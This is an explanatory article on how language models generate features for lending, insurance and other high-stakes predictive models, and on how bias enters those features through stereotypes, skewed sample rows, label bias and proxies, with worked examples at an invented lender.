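# Fairness and bias in features that language models generate for high-stakes decisions

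## How language models produce features for decisions about people

Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which applicant to interview and which patient needs extra care. The input variables of these models, such as a person's income, years in their current job or number of past hospital stays, are called *features*. Analysts used to construct most features by hand, and designing good ones required knowledge of the field. For example, somebody had to think of dividing monthly debt payments by monthly income before a credit model could use that ratio.

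Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of that work. They have learned from enormous amounts of text and can write code, so they can suggest that ratio from little more than the column names. A *generated feature* is a feature that a language model wrote code for, extracted from text, scored or inferred. The *downstream model* is the predictive model that uses the generated features to produce the decision or score. It is often a small, conventional model, such as a set of decision trees. A bank may therefore truthfully report that no language model decides on its loans, even though the inputs contain a language model's assumptions about job titles or neighbourhoods.

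A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law or the system's auditor forbids unjustified differences between groups. A *proxy* is a feature, or a set of features, that partly reveals a protected attribute. First names partly reveal sex, and postcodes in many cities partly reveal race, so deleting the sex and race columns can leave much of that information in the table.

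A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, where group membership is a protected attribute. The lender gives a language model the applicants' job titles, and the model returns a generated feature, a yes/no value called "stable occupation". The lender's credit model, which uses this feature, is the downstream model. If people in A and B tend to hold different jobs, "stable occupation" may also be a proxy for group membership.

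### Four ways to generate a feature

The language model can write code that transforms existing columns. Ordinary software then applies the code to everyone, and an auditor can read it. The model can also extract or score values from free text, such as a letter that accompanies a loan application, making a separate judgement for each person. It can infer a trait that nobody recorded, such as whether a patient has family support at home. Or it can act as an agent that builds an entire prediction pipeline and selects the columns that the downstream model receives.

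A language model could produce the feature "stable occupation" in more than one of these ways, and the method affects how an auditor can check it. If the model writes a list of job titles that count as stable, an auditor can dispute the entries. If it judges each applicant individually, the auditor has no list to review, only 1,000 separate judgments.

### Writing code: CAAFE and its acceptance rule

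*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) introduced CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering), which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old, but newer code-writing systems still mostly follow CAAFE's loop.

A run begins with a prompt that contains a description of the dataset, the column names, each column's data type, the percentage of missing values and ten random rows. It also contains the outcome to predict and an instruction that new columns should add real-world knowledge about the data. The language model has to reply using a template, with the feature's name, a comment headed "Usefulness" that explains why the feature should help, a few sample values of the columns involved, and then the Python code. The model may also drop columns that it considers redundant.

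For a dataset on throat infections in children, for example, CAAFE produced a feature that equals 1 when a patient has a temperature of at least 38 degrees and a runny nose. For a fictional passenger list, it divided age into five bands, from "Child" to "Senior", with the comment that different age groups might have different chances of the outcome. On a loan dataset, dividing age into bands would build a feature directly from a protected attribute, and the standard prompt contains no instruction against that. The safeguard is that the user has to confirm, before any code runs, that it contains no dangerous actions or biases.

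Next comes the test. CAAFE runs the code, trains a downstream model with the new column, and compares the result with what the model achieved before. The model here is TabPFN, a neural network for small tables. The comparison uses data held out from training, over ten random validation splits, and two measures. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. ROC AUC, or AUC for short, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (say, a borrower who repays) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. CAAFE's *acceptance rule* keeps the feature if

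(mean change in accuracy + mean change in AUC) / 2 > 0

and discards it otherwise. The loop runs ten times, and each round starts from the table with all the features accepted so far. When code crashes, the error message goes back to the language model. This happened to 52 features, 7.4% of the total, and CAAFE recovered every time.

The threshold is zero and, as Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge, the rule involves no statistical test, so any gain is enough, even one due to chance.

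CAAFE with GPT-4 raised mean AUC across 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822, and improved it on 11 of them. About three quarters of the mean gain came from tic-tac-toe, where AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.954 because the language model could write the game's winning lines into code. On German credit, a standard benchmark of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, AUC moved from 0.7824 to 0.7832. The standard deviation between train-test splits was 0.03, so a lender should read that as no improvement. The German credit table also includes age, foreign-worker status and a column that combines marital status with sex, and CAAFE puts all of these into the prompt by name.

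In a further experiment, Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names and the dataset description from GPT-4, and mean AUC fell back to 0.80, close to its starting value. The gain comes from what the model has learned about the things that words refer to, such as fevers, board games or job titles. Stereotypes can enter the features in the same way. Hollmann and colleagues advise users not to run CAAFE on demographic data, or else to double-check every feature, and they illustrate the danger with a toy dataset of doctors and nurses.

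### Longer searches: LLM-FE and MALMAS

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, took apart 15 methods from CAAFE onwards. Eight of them use the same greedy strategy: add the proposed feature if the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls on the validation data. In symbols, with φ for the features accepted so far, a method keeps φ_new when

loss(φ + φ_new) < loss(φ).

Much of the newer work goes into finding better candidates to put through such a test.

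CAAFE follows a single line of attempts and can get stuck. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) replaces this with an evolutionary search. The system stores feature programs and their validation scores in three separate pools, or "islands". It samples programs from one pool and puts them into the next prompt as examples for the language model to vary and combine. Programs with the same score form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from a cluster with score s is proportional to exp(s/τ). Stronger programs are therefore drawn more often, but weaker ones still appear, and a higher τ makes them appear more often. On German credit, accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.766. The paper's section on "bias mitigation" addresses language models' tendency to propose simple arithmetic such as addition and subtraction, not fairness.

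*Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes MALMAS, which divides feature generation among six specialised agents, each a language model with its own task. For example, one transforms single columns, another combines several, and a third computes summaries over groups of rows. A router picks which agents to run in each of four rounds, and the system adds the best-scoring features from each round to the table. It also keeps a record of what each agent tried, how much each feature helped, and general lessons that the language model draws from both. A run costs about 17 cents per dataset, so price is unlikely to be a barrier to using it.

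The agent that computes group summaries deserves an auditor's attention because its features describe a person by the group they belong to. For example, two applicants with identical savings can get different values for "average savings of applicants with the same occupation" if their occupations differ.

All three teams tested on German credit, which allows a rough comparison:

| Who measured | Measure | No generated features | CAAFE | LLM-FE | MALMAS |
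|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollmann and colleagues | AUC | 0.7824 | 0.7832 | – | – |
| Abhyankar and colleagues | accuracy | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.766 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | AUC | 0.756 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.775 |

Each team's method performs best in that team's own experiment. In the MALMAS experiment, the downstream model performed slightly worse with features from CAAFE or LLM-FE than with no generated features. The experiments use different language models, data splits and measures, so the rows are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to believe that the ranking is settled. *TabDAG* (2026), which introduced a newer method in November, also reports that pairwise rankings among feature-engineering methods remain uncertain.

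These numbers have two further problems for a lender. The German credit dataset's cost table counts accepting a bad risk as five times worse than refusing a good one, but accuracy counts both mistakes the same. The comparison also reports only overall scores, with no breakdown by sex, age or foreign-worker status. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation signal may favour transformations that correlate with sensitive attributes. They recommend marking protected columns in advance and running fairness audits before high-stakes use.

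### Writing rules from a few examples

Sometimes a lender has only a handful of labelled cases, for instance when it launches a new product. *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents FeatLLM, a method for this situation. The language model first describes, from general knowledge alone, how each column relates to the outcome. It then uses the examples to write ten conditions for each possible outcome. A condition for "will repay" might be that the applicant has held the same job for more than four years. A second prompt turns the conditions into code, which marks each condition as 1 if the person meets it and 0 otherwise.

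A linear model then learns how much each condition counts. For answer k the score is

max(w_k, 0) · z_k

where z_k is the list of ones and zeros and w_k the list of learned weights. The procedure repeats several times, with different subsets of rows or columns where the table is large, and the final prediction averages the resulting probabilities. Once the rules exist, predictions need no further calls to the language model.

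The language model sets the direction of every rule. Because of the max in that formula, training can switch a condition off but can never reverse it. If the model lists an occupation as a sign of default, but people in that occupation default less often in the data, the weight drops to zero and the applicant gets no credit for the occupation through that rule.

Across 13 datasets with few labelled examples, FeatLLM beat alternatives such as TabLLM, which sends each person's data through a language model, by 10% on average. This advantage doesn't extend to larger samples. In tests by Abhyankar and colleagues that used 80% of the German credit data for training, FeatLLM reached an accuracy of 0.707, compared with 0.751 for the original table.

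### Scoring text row by row

Institutions hold much of their information about people as text, such as letters, case notes and CVs. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) tests two workflows for turning text into columns. In the first, people choose the features and the language model fills in the values. For abstracts of scientific papers, the researchers chose criteria such as rigor, novelty and accessibility, and Meta's Llama 2 rated each abstract low, medium or high. In the second workflow, the model also proposes the features. GPT-4o received a description of the dataset, a definition of the outcome and 40 random rows, and returned a set of features with a prompt for extracting each one. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini then extracted the values row by row.

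The researchers wanted readable features. On the scientific abstracts, the 62 features built from their criteria predicted about as well as SciBERT, a language model that represents each abstract as 768 numbers with no readable meaning. But the researchers prompted Llama 2 to give a single value for rigor and no explanation. A "professionalism" feature produced the same way from job applications would have a clear name but no stated grounds for anyone's score.

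Barlier and Skrlj (2026) added a feedback loop in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*. In each round, GPT-5.4 proposes about 90 feature definitions, each with a name, a fixed set of values and a description. For book reviews, one feature grades how much substance a review has, from "very_detailed" to "barely_substantive". GPT-4.1-nano assigns a value to every row. A selection step then repeatedly adds the feature that raises AUC most, until no feature raises it or the set has ten. Between rounds, the system gives GPT-5.4 pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order, such as a failed crowdfunding project with a higher predicted chance of success than a successful one, and prompts it for a feature that separates them.

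With this feedback, the system needed 3 rounds on book reviews to match what an unguided search reached in 15, and on crowdfunding projects it needed 4. In lending, each pair would consist of a defaulter and a repayer with a lower score, and GPT-5.4 would search their texts for anything that distinguishes them. If the two differ in dialect or in the neighbourhood they mention, a feature that captures this difference will score well.

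### Inferring traits that nobody recorded

The methods so far stay fairly close to the record. FLAME, which Li, Shi and Ward (2024), in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, tested on people in a programme that diverts offenders from prison, fills in what the record lacks. The argument for it is that experienced case managers do the same: from a thin file they guess at a client's circumstances and needs. The method writes the guess out as a chain of reasoning,

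X → (P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₘ) → (O₁ ∧ … ∧ Oₗ) → Z.

X stands for the recorded features. The P's restate them as sentences, the O's are intermediate conclusions, Z is the inferred trait, and ∧ means "and". In the paper's example, a client has unstable work, little schooling, no partner and a drug problem, and lives in a high-crime area (the P's). The language model infers that the client has low socioeconomic status and lacks positive social support (the O's). It then infers that the client needs education, substance abuse treatment and community service (Z). The downstream model uses Z as a new feature alongside X.

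With input from people who know the field, the researchers first write 40 example rationales that lead from a person's features to the trait. A language model then produces many more in the same style (3,000 in one task). The researchers fine-tune a smaller model by continuing its training on these examples, then use it to infer the trait for everyone.

Including the inferred needs raised the AUC of gradient-boosted decision trees from 84% to 92% for predicting how clients would leave the programme. Such gains are weaker evidence that the inferred traits are meaningful than Li and colleagues suggest. A label can predict well without being true of the person, and the inferences could not be checked because nobody had recorded what support these clients needed. The paper's other experiment is more convincing because the true risk level was on file, and the fine-tuned models inferred it more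 accurately than conventional classifiers did.

The inferences also relied on where clients lived. The researchers supplied public data on the socioeconomic status of each zip code, and without it the language model extracted much less useful information. A client's neighbourhood therefore enters the downstream model a second time, in a feature labelled as a personal need.

### Building the whole pipeline

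An agent that builds a whole pipeline makes decisions about features as it cleans the data, fills gaps, drops and creates columns, trains models and keeps what works. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 such systems, with feature engineering as one of six stages, and found that over 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms. A more recent example, *TabFM-Auto* (2026), turns column names and a task description into code for everything around a pretrained prediction model, including the choice of past cases that the model receives as context for a new one. In lending, choosing which past borrowers to compare an applicant with is also a decision about people, but it never appears as a column that someone could inspect.

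It is hard to say how widely live credit or hiring systems use features generated by language models. According to *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), language models have so far had only limited impact on the state of the art in prediction from tables. They may be attractive more for saving labour than for improving accuracy.

### The acceptance rule at the invented lender

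Suppose that the lender's current model cannot tell its 1,000 applicants apart and approves them all, and that the lender later learns who would have repaid. "Stable occupation" sorts them as follows:

| | Yes, would repay | Yes, would default | No, would repay | No, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Group B | 245 | 30 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 605 | 70 | 145 | 180 |

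Approving everyone is correct for the 750 applicants who would repay, or 75.0%. Approving only those with a "yes" is correct for 605 repayers and for the 180 defaulters whom the lender now refuses, a total of 785, or 78.5%. AUC also improves, from 0.5 to about 0.76. The mean of the two changes is (0.035 + 0.263) / 2, or roughly 0.15. This is far above zero, so CAAFE's rule keeps the feature.

This calculation uses only the totals in the bottom row of the table, so it would give the same result however those totals were divided between groups A and B. Yet 105 of the 145 repayers who now lose their loans belong to group B.

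## How bias gets into a generated feature

Hollmann and colleagues distinguish three levels at which bias can enter CAAFE: the language model, the generated features and the downstream model. The language model learned from web text, which contains social stereotypes. A generated feature can encode one of those stereotypes, and the downstream model then learns from that feature and from historical records that may also be biased. CAAFE affects the downstream model only through the features, so Hollmann and colleagues leave bias in the downstream model to the user, who has to supply unbiased data.

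They illustrate the danger with an invented dataset in which the task is to predict, from a person's first name alone, whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. The prompt listed Anna, Laura and Sophia as nurses and Jack, Frank and Travis as doctors. GPT-4 proposed a feature called "end_with_a", which equals 1 if the name ends in "a". In its "Usefulness" comment, GPT-4 wrote that such names "might be more common in females" and that the feature could help if the two professions had a gender bias.

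Hollmann and colleagues find the comment reassuring because anyone who reads it can spot the bias. That works for name endings, but it would work less well for the invented lender's "stable occupation" feature. The comment there could truthfully read "people in stable jobs are more likely to repay", and a reviewer would still not know how the model had sorted the jobs.

It's also unclear how much of the bias came from GPT-4. Hollmann and colleagues chose six rows in which the last letter of the name perfectly separates doctors from nurses, so a program with no information about gender could have found the same pattern by searching name endings. Only the comment indicates that GPT-4 connected the pattern to gender. The example also ends with the proposed code, before any validation, so it doesn't test the acceptance rule.

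### A preference for simple arithmetic is a different bias

In papers on feature engineering, "bias" can also mean a technical tendency, such as favoring simple features. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, gave four language models 27 datasets and a list of 21 operators, such as adding two columns or averaging one column within groups defined by another. For each new feature, the model picked one operator and one or two columns. The researchers compared these choices with those of OpenFE, a conventional program that builds all possible features and keeps the most useful.

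Five operators (multiply, add, combine, divide and subtract) made up 93.6% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, and multiplication alone made up 32%. OpenFE needed ten operators to reach 90%. When the researchers replaced the operators' names with numbers, the preference for simple operators disappeared, so the order of the list was not the cause.

Küken and colleagues call this bias towards certain operators "not ethically concerning", which seems right. Multiplying columns too often may produce weak features, but it doesn't by itself favour men over women. The bias could still matter a little to an auditor, because the choice of language model may affect how many group summaries there are to examine. GPT-4o-mini practically never averaged a column within groups, while the two small open models, from Meta and Mistral, did so about one time in five, more often than they used any other operator. The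 models date from 2024, and newer ones may favour different operators.

### What the acceptance rule filters out

Hollmann and colleagues argue that the acceptance rule partly protects against social bias. If GPT-4 generates a feature based on a stereotype that has no basis in the data, the feature won't improve prediction, and CAAFE will discard it. They claim only a "slightly better defense" than using the language model's output directly, and they concede that the biases of the model and the dataset are probably not independent.

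The rule can accept even stereotypes with no basis in the data, because a chance gain is enough for a feature to pass. The experiment by Küken and colleagues suggests that some features do pass by chance. Their system also added a feature only if it raised AUC in cross-validation, but on test data the accepted features made prediction worse on average, by 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2% for Gemini-1.5-flash. They helped on only 10 and 6 of the 27 datasets, respectively. Küken and colleagues weren't looking for stereotypes, but a rule that accepts features that fail on new data will presumably accept some groundless stereotypes too. A higher threshold or a larger validation set should help.

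Neither will help with a stereotype that matches the data, because then the rule is working as designed. The texts that trained the language model and the records that the lender holds come from the same society, so the two will often agree. At the lender, 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay. Take a column that is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. It contains 400 of the 750 repayers but only 100 of the 250 defaulters, so its AUC is

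0.5 + (400/750 − 100/250) / 2 ≈ 0.57.

Accuracy stays at 75% because most people in both groups repay. The average change is above zero, so the rule keeps a feature that only marks group membership. More data would only make this result more certain.

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) provides some evidence of the same conflict in a related setting. It measured the predictions that language models made from tables and case notes, so it didn't test generated features. Pointing a 17-billion-parameter model to the most important column raised its accuracy, so a rule based only on accuracy would have selected that column. But this could also make the predictions less fair, because the column correlated with historically unequal access. Supplying up to ten further columns didn't reliably improve fairness and sometimes widened the gaps between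 subgroups.

Systems that learn from their own results could make bias worse. In Dong and colleagues' MALMAS system, if a feature scores well because it tracks group membership, the next rounds will probably produce variations on it.

### Stereotyped scores for categories

A language model may make hundreds of separate judgements to fill one column, but the acceptance rule tests only the column as a whole. Suppose the lender's model classified job titles one by one and answered "no" to "stable occupation" for 40 home care workers, all in group B, because it associates care work with insecure, badly paid jobs. Of those 40, 34 (85%) would repay, which is a higher rate than the average for all applicants.

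With the model's list, the lender's decisions are correct for 785 of 1,000 applicants. Moving home care workers to "yes" would be better for both the lender and the care workers. The lender would correctly approve 34 more repayers and wrongly approve 6 more defaulters, raising the number of correct decisions to 813. The number of repayers in group B who lose their loans would fall from 105 to 71.

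The acceptance rule only compares the list as the model wrote it (78.5%) with no list (75.0%), so it accepts the list. The mistake about care workers stays in because the rest of the list outweighs it. The claim that CAAFE discards stereotypes absent from the data therefore applies to a stereotype that has its own column, but much less to one that shares a column with useful judgements.

### Skewed sample rows

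Feature generators usually show the language model some rows from the table. CAAFE shows ten, and Abhyankar and colleagues note that LLM-FE may also include data samples. Ten rows can easily mislead. If the lender's prompt contains five people from each group, there is a 16% chance that most of the five from group B are defaulters, even though 70% of the group would repay. For group A the chance is 6%. The sample can therefore make group B look like a group that mostly defaults, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

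Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured how far such skews carry over into a model's output. They used four open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to generate whole rows of synthetic data rather than features. As they raised the share of Black people among the examples, the share in the generated rows rose roughly linearly for all four models, and more steeply when the prompt contained more examples. The models also reproduced links between group and outcome. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the generated women did too, while the rate for men stayed close to the 50% in the prompt.

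In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a malicious contributor who controls some of the 80 example rows. One dataset was Compas, which contains records of criminal defendants in the United States and whether they reoffended. The planted examples were African-American defendants with unremarkable records who reoffended. When 30% of the examples were planted, the gap between groups in the share with the favourable outcome grew from 13 to 25 percentage points in the rows that the model Granite-8B generated.

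The researchers then trained downstream models on the generated rows and tested them on real people. They measured the *demographic parity difference*, the gap between groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. When Mistral-7B generated the rows and 60% of the examples were planted, the gap grew from 5 to 35 points. The F1 score, a measure of predictive quality, rose from 0.52 to 0.55, so monitoring predictive quality alone would not have revealed the problem. Removing race from the downstream model's inputs reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

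The downstream figures are less reliable than those for the generated rows. For a random forest trained on Compas rows from Granite-8B, the gap grew from 12 to 29 points with 60% planted examples in one of the paper's experiments, but shrank from 52 to 41 in another. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

It is hard to say how much of this transfers to feature generation. CAAFE's ten rows are fewer than the smallest number Recasens and colleagues tried, so the rows probably influence the model less. A generated feature also has to pass validation on the real table, which a synthetic row does not. The study is good evidence that models copy skews from examples, but its percentages are not estimates for generated features.

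### Traits inferred from other traits

A language model that fills in unrecorded traits can attach a judgement to a person that nobody made about them. FLAME, the method of Li and colleagues, does this when it infers "low socioeconomic status" from unstable employment and little schooling. A carpenter who left school at 15 and moves between well-paid contracts would get the same label. The label can be mistaken for a new fact about the person, but it only combines two recorded facts with a generalisation about similar people.

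Some of the inferred needs are also nearly the same as existing data columns under new names. The diversion programme's service list recommends education support for clients without a high school diploma and peer mentoring for clients in high-crime areas.

The generalisation can also be false. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could describe the socioeconomic status of 50 zip codes from memory, and it gave wrong information for 17. (The paper's counts of right, wrong and missing answers add up to 55, so the exact error rate is uncertain.) For Cicero, Indiana, GPT-4 gave a median household income of $200,000 and a poverty rate of 0.5%, while the census figures were $72,280 and 12.3%. FLAME used public data for this reason. A lender that relies on the model's memory instead could give every applicant from a town the same wrong value. If such errors are more common for towns where one group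 lives, the feature will be less accurate for that group. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the errors followed this pattern.

They did check FLAME for racial bias. They searched the generated reasoning for racial terms and found none, and the racial distribution in the predictions resembled that in the true data. They conclude that the language model's biases do not carry over into the inferences, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The model can reason from a high-crime neighbourhood to a lack of positive social support without using racial terms. Similar distributions could also hide different error rates, for example if the model overrates the risk of some Black clients and underrates that of others. The inferred support needs cannot be compared with true data, because nobody recorded those needs.

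### Extraction that works less well for one group

A feature with a fair definition can still treat groups differently because the language model interprets some people's texts less accurately. Suppose the lender wants to know whether an applicant's letter describes a steady income. Groups A and B each submit 500 letters, 300 of which do. Many people in group B write in a second language, and the model recognises a steady income in 95% of the relevant letters from A but only 80% of those from B. It never reports a steady income when the letter doesn't describe one.

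The model then misses 15 people in group A and 60 in group B, so a "no" is wrong for 7% of the 215 people who get one in A and 23% of the 260 in B. A "no" is therefore much weaker evidence about a person from B, but a downstream model that doesn't have group as an input gives it the same weight for everyone. The feature would probably pass the acceptance rule, because it is right for most applicants.

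No stereotype is involved here, so an auditor who reads the prompt or the feature's description will find nothing to object to. Only a comparison with letters that people have labelled, done separately for each group, would reveal the difference. Averages can also mislead. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, adding text summaries could improve fairness on average while the worst gaps between subgroups continued to widen.

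### Labels that reward the wrong feature

Every method that tests features against an outcome assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. *Label bias* is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, for instance, so arrest records overstate the difference in crime between poor and rich areas. People with worse access to doctors have more undiagnosed illnesses, so their medical records make them look healthier than they are.

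Suppose the lender's branches phone late payers in group A and sort the matter out, but record some late payers in group B as defaulters. As a result, 70 of the 350 repayers in B have a default on file, spread evenly over those with and without a "stable occupation". The AUC of the pure marker of group membership rises from 0.57 against the true outcomes to 0.64 against the faulty records, which doubles its advantage over guessing. The AUC of "stable occupation", which distinguishes repayers from defaulters within each group, drops from 0.76 to 0.72.

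The errors raise the uninformative feature's score and lower the informative one's. Testing on held-out data does not correct this, because the held-out rows come from the same faulty records. A search that optimizes this score over many rounds will get better at predicting which customers the staff write up.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how label bias affects predictive models that don't use generated features. In the training and validation data of seven datasets, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the *equal opportunity difference*, the gap between groups in the share of truly qualified people who receive the favourable decision.

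In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with the original labels. It rose to 0.21 when the researchers flipped 20% of the high-earning women's labels, and to 0.55 when they flipped all of them. On German credit, with people aged 25 or under as the disadvantaged group, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.10 and then 0.25, and only the rise to 0.25 was statistically significant. Shrinking the disadvantaged group in the training data, which many people regard as a main cause of unfair models, had little effect on most of the datasets. When 20% of the labels were flipped, leaving the group out of the training data was sometimes better than including it.

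The models didn't receive sex or age as an input, so label bias did its damage through proxies, the other columns that correlate with those attributes. To measure how strong the proxies were, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. It reached an AUC of 0.93 for sex in Adult, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, an employment dataset. Even flipping every favourable label in Folktables only widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the columns most correlated with the protected attribute weakened the effect of label bias. Conversely, a generated feature that makes the group easier to infer will probably make faulty labels more harmful.

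### What generation can and cannot add

Whether a generated feature can do this when the group column isn't in the table depends on what "adding information" means. Let G be a person's group, X all the existing columns taken together, and Z a feature computed from X. The *mutual information* I(G; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about G. It is 0 if X reveals nothing and 1 bit if X settles a question that was fifty-fifty. A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* states that

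I(G; Z) ≤ I(G; X).

Anyone who knows X can compute Z, so learning Z afterwards gives them no further information about G. This holds however much world knowledge goes into the language model's formula, because the formula's only input is X. Even the average income of a postcode is a function of the postcode. The inequality does not cover a feature from outside the table, such as one extracted from an applicant's letter, which can add information about the group that no column contained.

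The inequality concerns the columns taken together, though, and single columns can look harmless. Imagine that the lender's table has two yes/no columns that divide the applicants as follows:

| Applied online | Has a landline | Applicants | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 250 | B |
| No | Yes | 250 | A |
| Yes | No | 250 | A |
| Yes | Yes | 250 | B |

Of the 500 people who applied online, 250 belong to group A and 250 to group B, and the same is true of those who didn't. The landline column is equally uninformative, so each column alone carries 0 bits of information about the group. Together they carry 1 bit, because everyone with exactly one "yes" is in A and everyone else is in B. If a language model proposes the feature "exactly one of the two" (the *exclusive-or*), that single column is identical to group membership.

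The new column adds no information to the table, but it may let the downstream model use information it couldn't use before. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, cannot separate A from B with the two original columns, because a weight on either one changes the scores of equally many people in both groups. With the new column, it separates them perfectly. A decision tree could combine the original columns, but the usual method of growing one picks a single column at a time, and neither column appears useful on its own.

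*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives this distinction a formal basis. It measures the information that a restricted class of models can extract, which means that computation can create usable information. Its example is an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies this idea to features, noting that a feature function creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

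The results for FLAME roughly fit this account. Adding the inferred support needs raised AUC by 15 percentage points for logistic regression, the simplest of the three downstream models, but by only 7 or 8 for a neural network and for boosted trees, which can learn more of the combinations without help. The fit is not exact because the language model also had the public data about zip codes.

Deleting a suspicious feature may therefore not be enough for the lender. If the exclusive-or column goes and the two original columns stay, a flexible model can still reconstruct the group from them. A feature can also do harm even when it reveals less about the group than its source does. An applicant's exact job title probably reveals more about group membership than the yes/no value of "stable occupation". But if 1,000 applicants have several hundred different job titles, there are too few people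 in each job for the downstream model to learn much from the titles. It can easily learn from a column with two values, and it then scores all home care workers using the value the language model assigned to their job.

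## Generated features in lending and insurance

Lenders already hold numbers such as income, debts and a credit score for most applicants, so much of the research on language models in lending looks for extra information in text. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers from this field. The features it describes include risk indicators that the language model BERT derives from text and psychological traits that ChatGPT infers. A loan description or job title may well help predict repayment, but it may also reveal how someone learned to write, where they live or which jobs are common in their group.

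### Scoring borrowers' own words

In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo (2024) turned loan descriptions into a risk score. Their data came from Lending Club, an American platform that connected borrowers with investors. Borrowers could explain in a few sentences why they wanted the money, and 119,101 loans had such a description. About 15% of these borrowers defaulted.

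The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict default from the description alone. They then added its output, a score between 0 and 1, to income, debt, credit score and a few other inputs in a conventional model made of decision trees. Each borrower's score came from a copy of BERT that had not trained on that borrower's loan. Otherwise, the score would partly reflect whether the borrower had defaulted, and the conventional model would learn to rely on it too much. Adding the score improved the conventional model's AUC and balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on defaulters and on repayers).

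The descriptions with the most extreme risk scores suggest how information about a borrower's group could affect the scores. Two borrowers wanted to consolidate debt, but "To consolidate debt. to pay off dept" received a score of 0.80, while "Debt consolidation with a lower APR" received 0.07, the lowest of all. Another high-scoring borrower mentioned God and a large family, and wrote "seem like every one thinking i suppose to help them". Dropping "is", as in "every one thinking", is common in African American English and among people who learned English as adults. Four of the five borrowers with the highest risk scores repaid their loans, as did four of the five with the lowest.

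Ten examples can't show that BERT penalises dialect or spelling, because the texts also differ in content. Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo did not measure a gap between groups, and their data include the borrower's state but not race, sex or age. They found that a standard readability score was almost the same for defaulters (66.3) and repayers (66.7), but that score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it is a poor measure of spelling. A lender could correct the spelling and grammar in a sample of descriptions, run BERT on them again, and see whose predicted risk changes.

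### Rewriting the loan officer's notes

In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite loan officers' texts in the same neutral style before scoring them, although their aim was accuracy rather than fairness. They used data on 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009, of which only 60 ended in default. A loan officer had written an assessment of each borrower, typically after a visit. The researchers pasted each assessment into ChatGPT and asked for the factors that supported repayment and those that could lead to default.

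They then trained models on the bank's structured data, with or without one of the two texts. These are the results when BERT processed the text:

| Input | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| With the officer's text | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| With ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |

PR-AUC measures how well a model picks out the rare defaulters without also flagging many repayers. ChatGPT's version gives a higher AUC, but the officer's text gives twice the PR-AUC. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT softened the language about the riskiest borrowers.

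The AUC advantage is also uncertain, because the test set of 738 borrowers included only about 18 defaulters. With so few, the usual formula gives an AUC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the difference between the two texts, although comparing both texts on the same borrowers reduces this uncertainty somewhat. ChatGPT's version had its largest profit advantage when the bank refused 350 to 380 of the 738 borrowers. But profits were highest when the bank refused fewer than 20, and the models with the officers' texts were generally better at identifying defaulters then.

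The changes in content matter more for fairness. In one published example, ChatGPT credited a borrower with "a stable social status and some resources", which the extract from the officer's text doesn't mention. When the officer noted another borrower's card balance, ChatGPT listed it as a risk because "financial strain" might prevent repayment, but this borrower repaid. The rewriting therefore adds ChatGPT's judgements to the text, and a downstream model can't separate them from what the officer saw.

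"His" was one of the fifteen most influential words in ChatGPT's texts. Wu and colleagues describe it as a word without concrete meaning, but written Chinese uses different characters for "his" and "her", so the word may have indicated the borrower's sex to the model. This is uncertain because writers also use the male form for people in general.

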